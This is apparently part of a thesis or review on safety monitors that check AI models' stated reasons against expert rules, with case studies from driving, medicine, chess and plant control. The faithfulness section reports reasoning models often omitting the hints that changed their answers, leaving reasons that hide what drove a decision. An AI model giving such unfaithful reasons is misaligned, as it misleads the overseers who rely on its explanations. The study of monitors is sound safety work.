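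One example is the description "a mailbox crosses the street". A parser identifies the mailbox as the actor and "crosses" as the verb. The monitor then searches ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, for links from "cross" to one of a few basic types of action and finds "move". Only people, animals and vehicles can move by themselves, so the monitor marks the description as unreasonable. Adding "in a hurricane" changes the result to reasonable, because the action becomes "propel" and a storm can propel a mailbox.

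The monitor tests whether a description is plausible, and false descriptions are often plausible. If the vision system reports a pedestrian on an empty road, nothing in everyday knowledge contradicts the report. Also, if the monitored system supplies its own context, a false report of a hurricane could make an implausible description pass, so a detector should get the weather from a separate source.

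The thesis applies these monitors to a March 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Radar and lidar (a laser scanner) detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, but the car's software classified the pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. Gilpin simulated the accident and entered these labels by hand. The vision monitor rejected them as inconsistent. The lidar monitor accepted the report of a large moving object to avoid, and a third monitor accepted the car's fast, straight course.

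That left two reasonable outputs with opposite recommendations. Another program resolved the conflict using a list of priorities. Passenger safety came first, which ruled out continuing towards a large moving object nearby, so the program discounted the vision labels and recommended slowing down and veering.

Gilpin already knew how the accident had happened, so the simulation can't show how often the method would raise false alarms. A larger test gives some idea. She corrupted about half the objects in a set of real driving scenes by swapping labels or changing sizes. With the safety priority, the system judged 93.5 percent of 18,538 objects correctly, compared with 85.6 percent when it reported every local error. False alarms made up 4.8 percent of all judgements, which means the system wrongly flagged nearly one in ten of the intact objects. One snapshot in the data has 69 labelled objects,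 so at that rate a car that identified them all correctly would get six or seven false alarms.

Other systems use everyday rules to correct labels. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, describes a program with rules about how vehicles behave near traffic lights and obstacles. If the surrounding traffic doesn't fit what the vision model reports, the program changes the report. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) argues that such rules can protect a car in rare situations that the vision model's training did not cover. But the program can introduce errors. If several drivers run a red light, it might change a correct "red" label to "green".

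### Splitting an explanation into claims

These monitors check what a system perceived. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for checking the reasons language models give for their answers. It has seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, including classifying supernovae, rating politeness and predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Ten experts helped write the criteria for these tasks. One sepsis criterion, for example, is that being over 65 makes rapid progression more likely. A language model drafted the criteria from the research literature, and the experts left about 90 percent of them unchanged. Using a model's draft saves the experts a lot of time, but the draft can influence the people who review it. It may also omit the same things that a language model's explanations omit.

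A judging model, GPT-5-mini, does the check. It first splits the explanation into claims that each state one fact, and merges repeated claims so that they get no extra credit. Splitting can lose a condition, so that "Raise the flow because the reactor is hot, unless the pump is failing" becomes bad advice because the exception for a failing pump is missing.

The judging model then discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't explain the prediction. On average, 77 percent of claims remain. If an explanation mentions that a patient looks distressed but the record contains no such observation, the claim gets no credit, even if distress would be relevant. A judging model that misreads the record can also accept an invented symptom as a good reason.

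### Judging and combining the claims

For each criterion, the judging model collects the related claims and labels the group "complete", "partial" or "none", worth 1, 0.5 or 0. It judges claims in groups because one fact may satisfy only part of a criterion. For example, SIRS, a checklist that doctors use for sepsis, requires at least two signs of inflammation, so a high temperature satisfies it only when combined with another sign, such as a fast heart rate.

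Each claim takes the highest score among its groups, and the explanation's score is the average over all $n$ claims:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k \in K_i} s_k$$

Here $K_i$ is the set of criteria related to claim $i$, and $s_k$ is the score of the group for criterion $k$. Claims that the judging model discarded or could not match count as 0. An invented sepsis explanation shows how this works:

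| Claim | Relation to the criteria | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A temperature of 102°F suggests sepsis | Supports | 1 |
| A fast heart rate suggests sepsis | Supports | 1 |
| The patient arrived on a Tuesday | Irrelevant | 0 |
| Low blood pressure makes sepsis less likely | Contradicts | 0 |

The total score is 0.5. The last two claims get the same score because "none" covers both irrelevant and contradictory claims. Grouping them is reasonable for grading explanations, but a conflict detector needs a separate label for contradictions because the mistake about blood pressure could cause a doctor to miss a case, unlike the harmless remark about Tuesday.

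Averaging makes this worse, because a long explanation can hide a contradiction. Adding eight sound claims would raise the score to 0.83 without correcting the mistake. Taking the highest score can also hide a contradiction. The claim "The reactor is hot, so the flow should fall" satisfies the criterion "reactor temperature should affect the flow" but contradicts "flow should rise with reactor temperature". It receives the higher of the two scores, which is 1. The formula also has no penalty for omissions, so an explanation whose only claim is sound scores 1 even if it leaves out the most important reason.

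A detector could instead flag an explanation for a single contradiction, but it would then be very sensitive to errors by the judging model. If the judging model wrongly reported a contradiction for 2 percent of sound claims, and these errors were independent, the detector would flag about 18 percent of explanations made up of ten sound claims.

Nobody knows whether the real error rate is that low. Havaldar and colleagues had six machine learning PhD students, trained by the experts, check the steps on 35 explanations with 295 claims, and reported moderate to substantial agreement. The experts also reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task and largely agreed with the labels, although the medical tasks needed extra changes to the judging model's instructions. These checks support using the score to compare models, but five explanations per task are far too few to estimate how often a hospital's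 detector would be wrong.

### Expert reasons and correct answers

Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models with four styles of prompt. Average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 in cosmology and psychology, but only from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. With the simplest prompt, four of the six models averaged below 0.5 on sepsis. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore probably flag a large share of those four models' sepsis explanations.

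The study found no consistent link between these scores and accuracy. For most combinations of task and prompt, the correlation was weak or not statistically significant, although the researchers calculate that they had enough data to detect a correlation of 0.3. A low score is therefore poor evidence that an answer is wrong. Contradictions might be better evidence, but the benchmark can't be used to test this because its scores don't distinguish contradictions from irrelevant remarks.

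### Rules with reversed conditions

Judging a claim often means deciding whether a reading satisfies a rule, and language models can be bad at this. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turns 118 rules written by engineers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about maintaining equipment such as chillers, boilers and pumps. In each question, the model is given the sensor conditions that triggered a rule and must pick, for example, the most likely cause.

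Five experts rated explanations that one model, Mistral Large, wrote for 27 questions. The ratings were mostly favourable, but agreement between pairs of experts was only 0.22 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. De Silva and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to one expert.

A bad reason can pass a check that only compares each claim with the data. In one example, a pump's motor drive was running at its daily average output while the pressure was more than 4 psi away from its target. According to the model, the average output showed that the pump was under a stable and expected load, so the pressure sensors probably needed calibration or repair. Every reading in the explanation was correct, but an expert rated the explanation 2 out of 10 and objected that the drive should have been changing speed to correct the pressure, and that its steadiness was the fault.

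To test whether models pay attention to the conditions, the researchers reversed the comparisons in the rules and added the option "None of the above". For a chiller that is switched off but drawing more than 5 kilowatts, the reversed condition would be less than 5 kilowatts, which needs no repair. The old answer was now wrong, but models often chose it anyway:

| Model | Kept the old answer | Chose "None of the above" | Chose another option |
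|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 20.7% | 15.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 50.2% | 15.5% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Small | 48.8% | 16.6% | 34.6% |

The researchers later extended the test to eight models, and none chose "None of the above" more than 24 percent of the time. Mistral Large, whose explanations the experts had rated, was not among the three in the table, so these results don't show that one model both explained its answers well and ignored the conditions. Some models may also be reluctant to choose "None of the above" in any test. Even so, this weakness would be serious in a judging model, which has to distinguish "flow should rise when the reactor is hot" from "flow should fall when the reactor is hot".

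Ordinary software can compare a stated reason with an expert rule more reliably than a language model can. For Claude Opus 4.6, each additional calculation or comparison in a rule reduced the odds of a correct answer by 47 percent. Across 17 models, rewriting the conditions as prose lowered accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Designers should therefore keep expert rules in symbolic form. The language model could extract "temperature, high, flow down" from a sentence, and a few lines of code could compare the direction with the rule. An extraction error could still make the check wrong, but an engineer could see it in the log.

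### More than one sufficient reason

A written explanation may give one true reason and leave out another that would have been enough by itself. Sonna and Grastien (2026) study this problem in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, using small medical classifiers that produce no written explanations. They use abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of patient facts that guarantee the classifier's diagnosis whatever the other facts are.

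They compare these with "critical" symptoms, which clinicians consider sufficient for a diagnosis. For each patient with the critical symptoms, a program sets those symptoms aside and tests whether the remaining facts still guarantee the same diagnosis. If they do, the classifier has a reason that doesn't depend on the critical symptoms, and the case counts as misaligned.

On both datasets the researchers fully analysed, the classifiers gave the expected diagnosis in every critical case. But on the breast cancer data, even the best-aligned classifier was aligned in only about 14 percent of these cases. On the heart disease data, misalignment ranged from less than 6 percent to about 14 percent.

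These figures are weak evidence about real clinicians, because the researchers extracted the critical symptoms from the training data without asking doctors to confirm them. The breast cancer rule also looks backwards, since it treats a low value for concave points in the outlines of cell nuclei as part of a sufficient sign of cancer, although high values are typical of malignant tumours. The labels may be reversed, because the study counts 357 positive cases, and the standard version of the dataset has 357 benign tumours.

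The definition of alignment is also very strict, since a doctor who has two good reasons for a diagnosis can count as mistaken. Sonna and Grastien therefore propose a looser version, in which only one of the classifier's explanations must contain the critical symptoms. This would be too loose for a controller. Suppose a controller raises the coolant flow whenever the reactor is hot and also every day at 3 p.m. If the reactor is hot at 3 p.m., the controller passes because it has one good explanation, although the time alone would have produced the same action.

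### Reasons that did not drive the decision

A written reason can also satisfy every expert rule without having influenced the decision. Suppose a language model raises the coolant flow only because it is 3 p.m., but writes that the reactor is hot. The reactor is hot, and heat is a good reason to raise the flow, so the written reason passes the expert check. Comparing the action with the text, as *Drive the Thoughts* does for planned driving paths, doesn't reveal the problem because the two agree.

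This is a problem of faithfulness, and it is harder to control in stated reasons than in attributions. SHAP calculates attributions from the controller's outputs, but a stated reason need not match the process that produced the action. Havaldar and colleagues treat faithfulness as separate from expert alignment, and T-FIX doesn't measure it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before answering mention what influenced the answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. A detector that relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

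Both models date from early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. They may not be easier to check, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor. A plant that replaces its language model should therefore repeat any tests of its detector.

A more direct approach is to change the inputs and see whether the answer changes. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. In one example, a model is given three documents about long COVID and recommends calcium supplements, which are not an effective treatment. A program runs the model with different combinations of the documents and finds that it recommends an ineffective treatment whenever the second document is present. If the model's explanation had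 cited only the first document, this test would have shown that it left out the second.

The number of combinations grows from eight with three documents to 1,024 with ten. The program can skip some of them, but a controller with many inputs would still need a shorter list. Removing documents one at a time takes less computation but can miss an influence, because two documents that recommend the same treatment can each make up for the other's absence.

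For the reactor, the detector could rerun the language model with the clock set to 3 a.m. and all other inputs unchanged. If the proposed flow falls, the time of day affected the proposal and the explanation left it out. Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so the detector would need several runs at each time to rule out chance. All of these runs would have to finish before the valve needs to move.

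## What can cause a conflict and how to find the cause

If rerunning the model shows that the time of day raised the proposed flow, the engineers know what drove the proposal but not whether anything is wrong. Perhaps workers load a fresh batch of chemicals at 3 p.m. every day, and the model has learned to start cooling before the heat arrives. A detector with a rule against using the clock would flag the proposal whether or not there was a batch.

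### Four assumptions behind a flag

An attribution should match the expected reason if four assumptions hold:

- M: The decision model is sound, so it uses its inputs in the way the task requires.
- E: The explanation is faithful.
- K: The expert rule is right and applies to the current situation.
- I: The inputs are correct and mean what the detector takes them to mean.

In symbols, $M \wedge E \wedge K \wedge I \Rightarrow \text{no flag}$. If the detector's code and threshold are sound, a flag therefore means that at least one of the four is false, but it doesn't show which.

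Bad inputs are an easily overlooked cause of conflict. An input can be wrong because a sensor failed, as in Nielsen and Jensen's power plant, or it can be recorded as intended and then misread. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) studied pneumonia patients, 91 percent of whom had a recorded heart rate of zero. Zero was a code for "not measured or assumed normal". A detector that took the zeros literally would flag a model that correctly didn't treat them as a sign of a much higher risk of death.

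### Conflict sets and diagnosis

Engineers face the same problem when a circuit gives the wrong output and any of several parts could be at fault. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) and de Kleer and Williams's *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987) set out a general method. Both start from a description of how a device behaves when all its parts work. If a measurement contradicts a prediction from that description, the parts the prediction depends on can't all be working, and they form a "conflict set". De Kleer and Williams also count processes and steps in a logical inference as parts, so the method can be applied to M, E, K and I.

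A diagnosis is a set of faults that accounts for every contradiction and includes no unnecessary fault. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal "hitting sets", which contain at least one member of every conflict set and would no longer do so if any member were removed.

Suppose the engineers have checked the sensors, so I is true. The controller raises the flow at 3 p.m., and the attribution gives all the credit to the clock and none to the temperature. This breaks two rules. K1 requires a high reactor temperature to be the reason for raising the flow, and K2 forbids any influence from the time of day. The conflict sets are {M, E, K1} and {M, E, K2}, and there are three diagnoses:

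| Diagnosis | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| M | The controller follows the clock for no good reason |
| E | The explanation software has swapped the clock and temperature columns |
| K1 and K2 | The afternoon batch makes it right to cool early and by the clock |

K1 alone isn't a diagnosis because it would leave the second flag unexplained. A person can find the diagnoses by hand when there are only a few rules, but a monitor with hundreds of rules would need an algorithm. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that Reiter's published algorithm can miss some diagnoses, and they corrected it.

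De Kleer and Williams also use probabilities to decide which diagnosis to test first. Suppose that before the flags, the engineers put the chance of an unsound controller at 5 percent, of an unfaithful explanation at 10 percent, and of an error in each rule at 10 percent. In the simplest version of the method, they discard every combination of faults that fails to explain both flags, then rescale the rest to add up to 100 percent. The chance that the explanation is unfaithful rises to 65 percent, that the controller is unsound to 33 percent, and that both rules are wrong to 7 percent. (These overlap because several faults can occur together.)

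The best next test is the one expected to leave the least uncertainty, which the method measures as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th combination of faults. A decisive test of the explanation would remove 0.93 bits of uncertainty on average, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Finding out whether both rules are wrong would remove only 0.35 bits, so the engineers should test the explanation first.

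They can do this by changing the clock and the temperature in a copy of the controller. If the flow responds as the attribution indicated, they can rule out E. The chance that the controller is unsound is then 84 percent, and the chance that both rules are wrong is 17 percent. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one diagnosis reaches a threshold such as 90 percent, or higher if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. At 84 percent, the engineers should continue.

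These figures assume that faults are independent, which is doubtful for expert rules. The afternoon batch makes K1 and K2 wrong for the same reason. If the initial chance of both being wrong had been 5 percent, rather than the 1 percent that independence implies, the controller and the rules would now each have a 51 percent chance of being at fault. Breaking ten rules from one engineer may therefore be little more evidence against a controller than breaking one.

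A test can also show that no single fault explains a conflict. In an example from Reiter, a circuit has four diagnoses, which predict a value of either 4 or 6 at one point. The measured value is 5, which rules out all four, and four larger diagnoses with three faults each replace them. Similarly, a flag could have more than one cause. If changing the inputs showed that the attribution was wrong, the engineers should correct it and run the comparison again rather than dismiss the flag as an error in the explanation, because the controller's true response to temperature could also break a rule.

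### The order of tests

De Kleer and Williams assume that every measurement takes the same effort. In a plant, some tests take milliseconds and others take an engineer an afternoon, so it makes sense to start with the quick tests and those that other tests depend on.

| Test | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor check | Whether the readings are right | Whether the controller should use them |
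| Second explanation method | Whether a bug or sampling error in the first method caused the flag | Whether both methods share a defect |
| Direct change of the input | Whether the input moves the output | Whether it should |
| Simulation of the action | Whether the action is safe now | Whether the same reason would be safe at another time |
| Expert review | Whether the rule is right and applies here | Whether the readings and the attribution are right |

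The sensor check comes first because a false reading makes every later comparison with the plant unreliable. The check can still miss an intermittent fault. For example, a loose wire can give a false temperature when the controller acts and a correct one a minute later. De Kleer and Williams exclude such faults from their theory.

In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) recommend testing an explanation's faithfulness before its other qualities, because developers can do this technical task without involving users. Comparing the explanation with one from a second method is a weak test of faithfulness. Bove and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions, so their results can differ even when both are faithful. Two methods can also agree without being faithful, for instance if both fill in missing inputs in the same unrealistic way.

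Changing the input directly gives stronger evidence and may need fewer runs of the model. Designers who can run a copy of the controller could reasonably make this their second step and use another explanation method only if the result is unclear. If the output doesn't change, the attribution may still be right, because another input may be enough to keep the output the same.

Simulation tests the consequences of the controller's reasons. If the simulated reactor overheats, the proposal is dangerous whatever caused the flag. If the reactor is fine, the controller may still be unsound, so the engineers would also have to simulate a hot reactor at 3 a.m. The simulator must also be accurate. If its designers left out the 3 p.m. batch, it will show the controller overcooling the reactor and make a good decision look bad.

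### Irrelevant marks on chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, provide an example of a direct change. They trained networks the same way as several recently published COVID-19 detectors. The X-rays of infected patients came from one collection, assembled largely from figures in scientific publications, and the X-rays of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore separated the infected from the uninfected perfectly.

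Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction, sometimes marked the lungs but also frequently marked the letters that show which side of the body is which. These letters differed in style between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the letters affected the predictions by swapping them between an infected and an uninfected patient's image. A letter in the style common among infected patients raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them.

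Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the letters had a significantly larger effect, so the explanation was correct, at least about the letters. The rule that a letter's style is no sign of infection is also correct, and the inputs were accurate, since such letters belong on X-rays. The decision model is therefore the only remaining possible cause of the conflict.

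A test at a different hospital would have given a less complete answer. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, but some of the remaining half could also have come from shortcuts. For example, patient position differed between infected and uninfected people in both datasets.

Some shortcuts have no location that a map could highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19* found that sharpness and contrast could separate infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, a public dataset. Three datasets curated by medical professionals did not have these two shortcuts. A network that relied on the sharpness of the lungs might never break a rule such as "the lungs should matter most."

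### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A bad explanation can prevent a flag as well as cause one. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained programs to play Pong, a video game in which two players use paddles to return a ball. Importance maps for ordinary neural networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a detector with the rule "the ball should matter" would have found nothing wrong. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the networks scored no better than random play.

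The researchers found the cause by training another kind of agent, whose decisions depend on named quantities such as the distance between two objects. They then converted it into a readable decision tree. The tree's moves depended largely on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This works in normal play because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99 percent correlated.

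Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test by itself, because the networks had never seen a screen without one. The decision tree is therefore important additional evidence, although it came from a different agent. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the readable agent's inputs, it learned to play both the normal game and the version with the opponent hidden.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) had mapped another strong Pong agent. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. The study attributed this to the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent, which need little attention from frame to frame. The two agents may have played differently, but neither set of maps singled out the opponent's paddle. For a controller, an engineer would need to break the correlation on purpose, for example by simulating a hot reactor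 at an hour when it is normally cool.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain that this pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their risk.

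None of the first three tests would have found the cause. The patients did have asthma. The rule was readable, so there was no doubt about the explanation, and removing asthma from a patient's record would only have confirmed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Testing accuracy on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, because the rule made predictions for those patients more accurate. Finding the cause required knowing how hospitals treated people with asthma.

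Whether M or K is at fault depends on the model's purpose. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes such a model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients normally receive, so the rule "asthma raises the risk" doesn't apply. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care, and the rule is right about that risk.

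The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which no one could interpret. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they never confirmed it. They could have corrected that fault, but they rejected the networks because there might be others they didn't know about. They chose logistic regression instead, which was less accurate. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

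Their caution looks justified. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets, it again associated asthma with lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but recommend investigating before editing the model. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the chest pain pattern went unnoticed in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it. A detector with an expert rule for asthma but none for chest pain would also miss that pattern.

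### Chess ideas that experts lacked

Sometimes a conflict arises because the experts are missing something. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns associated with its plans and kept only those that another program could learn to use and that contained information absent from human games.

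In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps its advantage. A detector built from ordinary chess principles would probably flag the reason for this move, and the error would be in K, because those principles don't cover the plan.

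Four top grandmasters studied examples of such ideas, and all four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. The group was small, and the test measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the players won more games. Still, the result suggests that experts can learn from an unexpected reason and could then add it to their rules.

A detector could give the queen move and the asthma prediction the same score, although the queen move is a good plan and acting on the asthma prediction could kill patients. The score measures how far the model's reasons depart from what experts wrote down, so a conflict by itself is evidence only that those reasons are unexpected. To treat it as evidence of danger, engineers need good grounds to trust the inputs, the explanation and the rule, and they need to show that acting on the model's reason could cause harm.

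De Kleer and Williams distinguish two ways to respond to such a surprise. A technician repairing a circuit assumes the design is correct and looks for a broken part, while a scientist assumes the theory is wrong and revises it. A monitor that attributes every conflict to an error in the decision model assumes, like the technician, that the existing knowledge is correct, which would have been true for the X-ray networks but not for AlphaZero.

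In chess, it is fairly easy to check which view is right, because players can analyse a surprising move with a strong program or play the position out many times. Schut and colleagues chose the game partly because its answers are much easier to verify than those at the frontiers of science or medicine. Reactor engineers can't try an unfamiliar cooling strategy a thousand times on the real plant, and their simulator may not model the effect that makes the strategy work.

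## How well conflicts reveal unsafe proposals

A plant installs a monitor to prevent unsafe actions, but a conflict detector checks the reasons a model gives for its proposals. Even a detector that classified every reason correctly would miss some unsafe proposals and flag some safe ones.

| Coolant controller's proposal | Action | Reason | Conflict detector | Action check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
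| Cut the flow because the reactor is hot | Unsafe | Bad | Flags it | Stops it if a limit covers the case |
| Raise the flow because the reactor is hot, but by far too little | Unsafe | Acceptable | Misses it | Stops it if a limit covers the case |
| Raise the flow by the right amount because it is 3 p.m. | Safe | Bad | Flags it | Passes it |

The detector misses the increase that is too small because temperature pushes the flow in the right direction. The engineers could add the expected size of the influence to the domain model, such as the two units of flow per degree in the earlier reactor formula. But anyone who knows that size can calculate the right flow and put it in an action check, which needs no attribution.

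The 3 p.m. flag is a false alarm for the operator on duty but may be a useful warning for the engineers who maintain the controller. This makes false alarms hard to count, because a vendor could excuse every one as a useful warning.

### When unsafe proposals are rare

Suppose 1 percent of proposals are unsafe, and the detector flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the safe ones. Of 10,000 proposals, it flags 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. The share of flags that mark an unsafe proposal is

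$$\frac{80}{80 + 990} \approx 7.5\%$$

Making the detector more sensitive would barely help. If it caught all 100 unsafe proposals, the share of flags that are correct would rise only to 9.2 percent, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would raise it to 45 percent. Flags also become less reliable as the controller improves, because fewer of its proposals are unsafe. If only 0.1 percent of proposals are unsafe, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

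Test results can therefore look much better than a monitor's performance in use. In a test set where 9 percent of cases are unsafe, the same detector would have a precision (the share of flags that are right) of 44 percent. Its recall (the share of unsafe cases it flags) would still be 80 percent. A very high false alarm rate can also make precision poor, as it probably did for ExCyDER.

### Measuring harm as well as flags

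Precision and recall treat all errors of one type as equally serious, and they ignore what happens after a flag. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include the consequences:

- Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- Residual hazard is how much safer it would be with a perfect model than it is with the monitored one.
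- Availability cost is how much of its normal work the system loses because of the monitor.

Each measure is an average over the situations the system is likely to encounter. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model.

In the example with 10,000 proposals, suppose each unsafe action causes one unit of harm and each needless stop loses one unit of production. If every flag leads to a safe stop, the safety gain is 80/10,000, or 0.008 per proposal. The residual hazard is 0.002 and the availability cost is 0.099. If stopping is itself risky, and one needless stop in ten causes an accident with one unit of harm, the monitor prevents 80 units of harm and causes 99. Its safety gain is then −0.0019, although its precision and recall are unchanged.

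Guerin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate all the future consequences of a prediction, so engineers have to approximate them and use a labelled test set. That test set has to be representative. If it has no case of a hot reactor at 3 a.m., testing will show no safety benefit from detecting that the controller relies on the clock.

### Inconsistent reasoning in a driving model

*Drive the Thoughts* reports figures on whether disagreement signals danger. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from the chip maker NVIDIA, writes a short explanation, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and then outputs a trajectory, its planned path for the next 6.4 seconds. The study compares the explanation with the trajectory, not with expert rules, so it is only indirect evidence about conflict detection.

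The researchers collected 150 explanations and their trajectories from simulated scenes that NVIDIA had rebuilt from real drives. People judged the explanations without using the trajectories and accepted 100 as reliable, meaning that they fit the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Of the 50 rejected explanations, 43 contained a claim that the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane.

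The monitors' test used only the 100 reliable explanations. In 26 of these cases, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre, and 7 of those 26 trajectories were unsafe. Of the other 74, only 2 were unsafe. A trajectory was therefore about ten times as likely to be unsafe when it did not match its explanation.

The best monitor detects disagreement automatically by asking a language model to score how consistent the two are from 1 to 5 and flagging scores of 1 or 2. Coordinates alone can mislead the language model. In the trash-bin example, the road bent right, so the car finished 6.58 metres to the right of its original heading even though it had moved left within its lane. When the researchers added the car's position relative to the lane, Claude Opus 5.5's precision in detecting inconsistency rose from 55 to 84 percent and its recall rose from 69 to 81 percent.

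The next table shows how well the monitors detected unsafe trajectories, which is a different task. The "lane-aware" monitors use the added lane position. The label-matching monitor turns the explanation and the trajectory into standard labels and checks whether the labels match. The last three monitors ignore the explanation. The two versions of SelfOracle flag camera images that differ from those of normal driving, and Time Headway flags any road user in the area the car could reach within two seconds.

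| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91) | Precision | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 7 (78%) | 18 | 28% | Not measured |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 (78%) | 21 | 25% | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 7 (78%) | 32 | 18% | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 (78%) | 38 | 16% | 0.10 s |
| Label matching | 2 (22%) | 20 | 9% | 0.002 s |
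| Time Headway | 4 (44%) | 33 | 11% | Not reported |
| SelfOracle, simpler version | 3 (33%) | 16 | 16% | Not reported |
| SelfOracle, variational version | 0 (0%) | 3 | 0% | Not reported |

A better language model would do little to raise the low precision. A monitor that reproduced the human consistency labels exactly would raise 26 flags, and only 7 of them (27 percent) would be correct, because most of the inconsistent trajectories were safe departures from the text. Opus 5.5 already reaches 28 percent. If 1 percent of trajectories were unsafe instead of 9 percent, the precision of the Opus 5.5 monitor would fall to about 4 percent.

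The recall of 78 percent is very uncertain because it is based on only nine cases, which are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent. The researchers therefore searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and picked out another 15 unsafe trajectories with reliable explanations. The lane-aware monitors flagged 7 to 10 of them, depending on the language model. In 5 of the 15 cases, the trajectory matched the explanation, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have missed them.

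None of the monitors in the table is a proper action check. Time Headway monitors nearby road users and SelfOracle monitors images, but neither tests the planned path. One inconsistent trajectory turned left into the kerb, which a simple check would catch given the kerb's position. The researchers say stronger monitors might detect more unsafe trajectories, but their simulator doesn't supply the physical boundaries and traffic-light states these monitors need. The results therefore don't show that checking the explanation works better than checking the action.

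These results also give little support for comparing stated reasons with expert rules. The test included only explanations that people had judged sound, so a good expert check should have passed all nine unsafe cases. The rejected explanations are more relevant, because people rejected them for conflicting with the scene, safe driving or logic. Eight of those 50 (16 percent) came with an unsafe trajectory, compared with 9 percent of the sound ones. The higher rate is encouraging, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

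The results may also depend on the driving model. *Drive the Thoughts* cites an evaluation which found that written reasoning influences the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION, another driving model.

### The cost of a late flag

Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan ten times a second, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically takes 3.75 seconds to judge one. A car going 30 miles an hour travels about 50 metres in that time. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, warn that if a monitor takes too long to notice an undetected object, even full braking may not prevent a collision.

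Jev 1.14 is fast enough because it returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing text, but it raised the most false alarms of the four language models with lane information. Checking every plan may be unnecessary, since consecutive plans overlap by several seconds.

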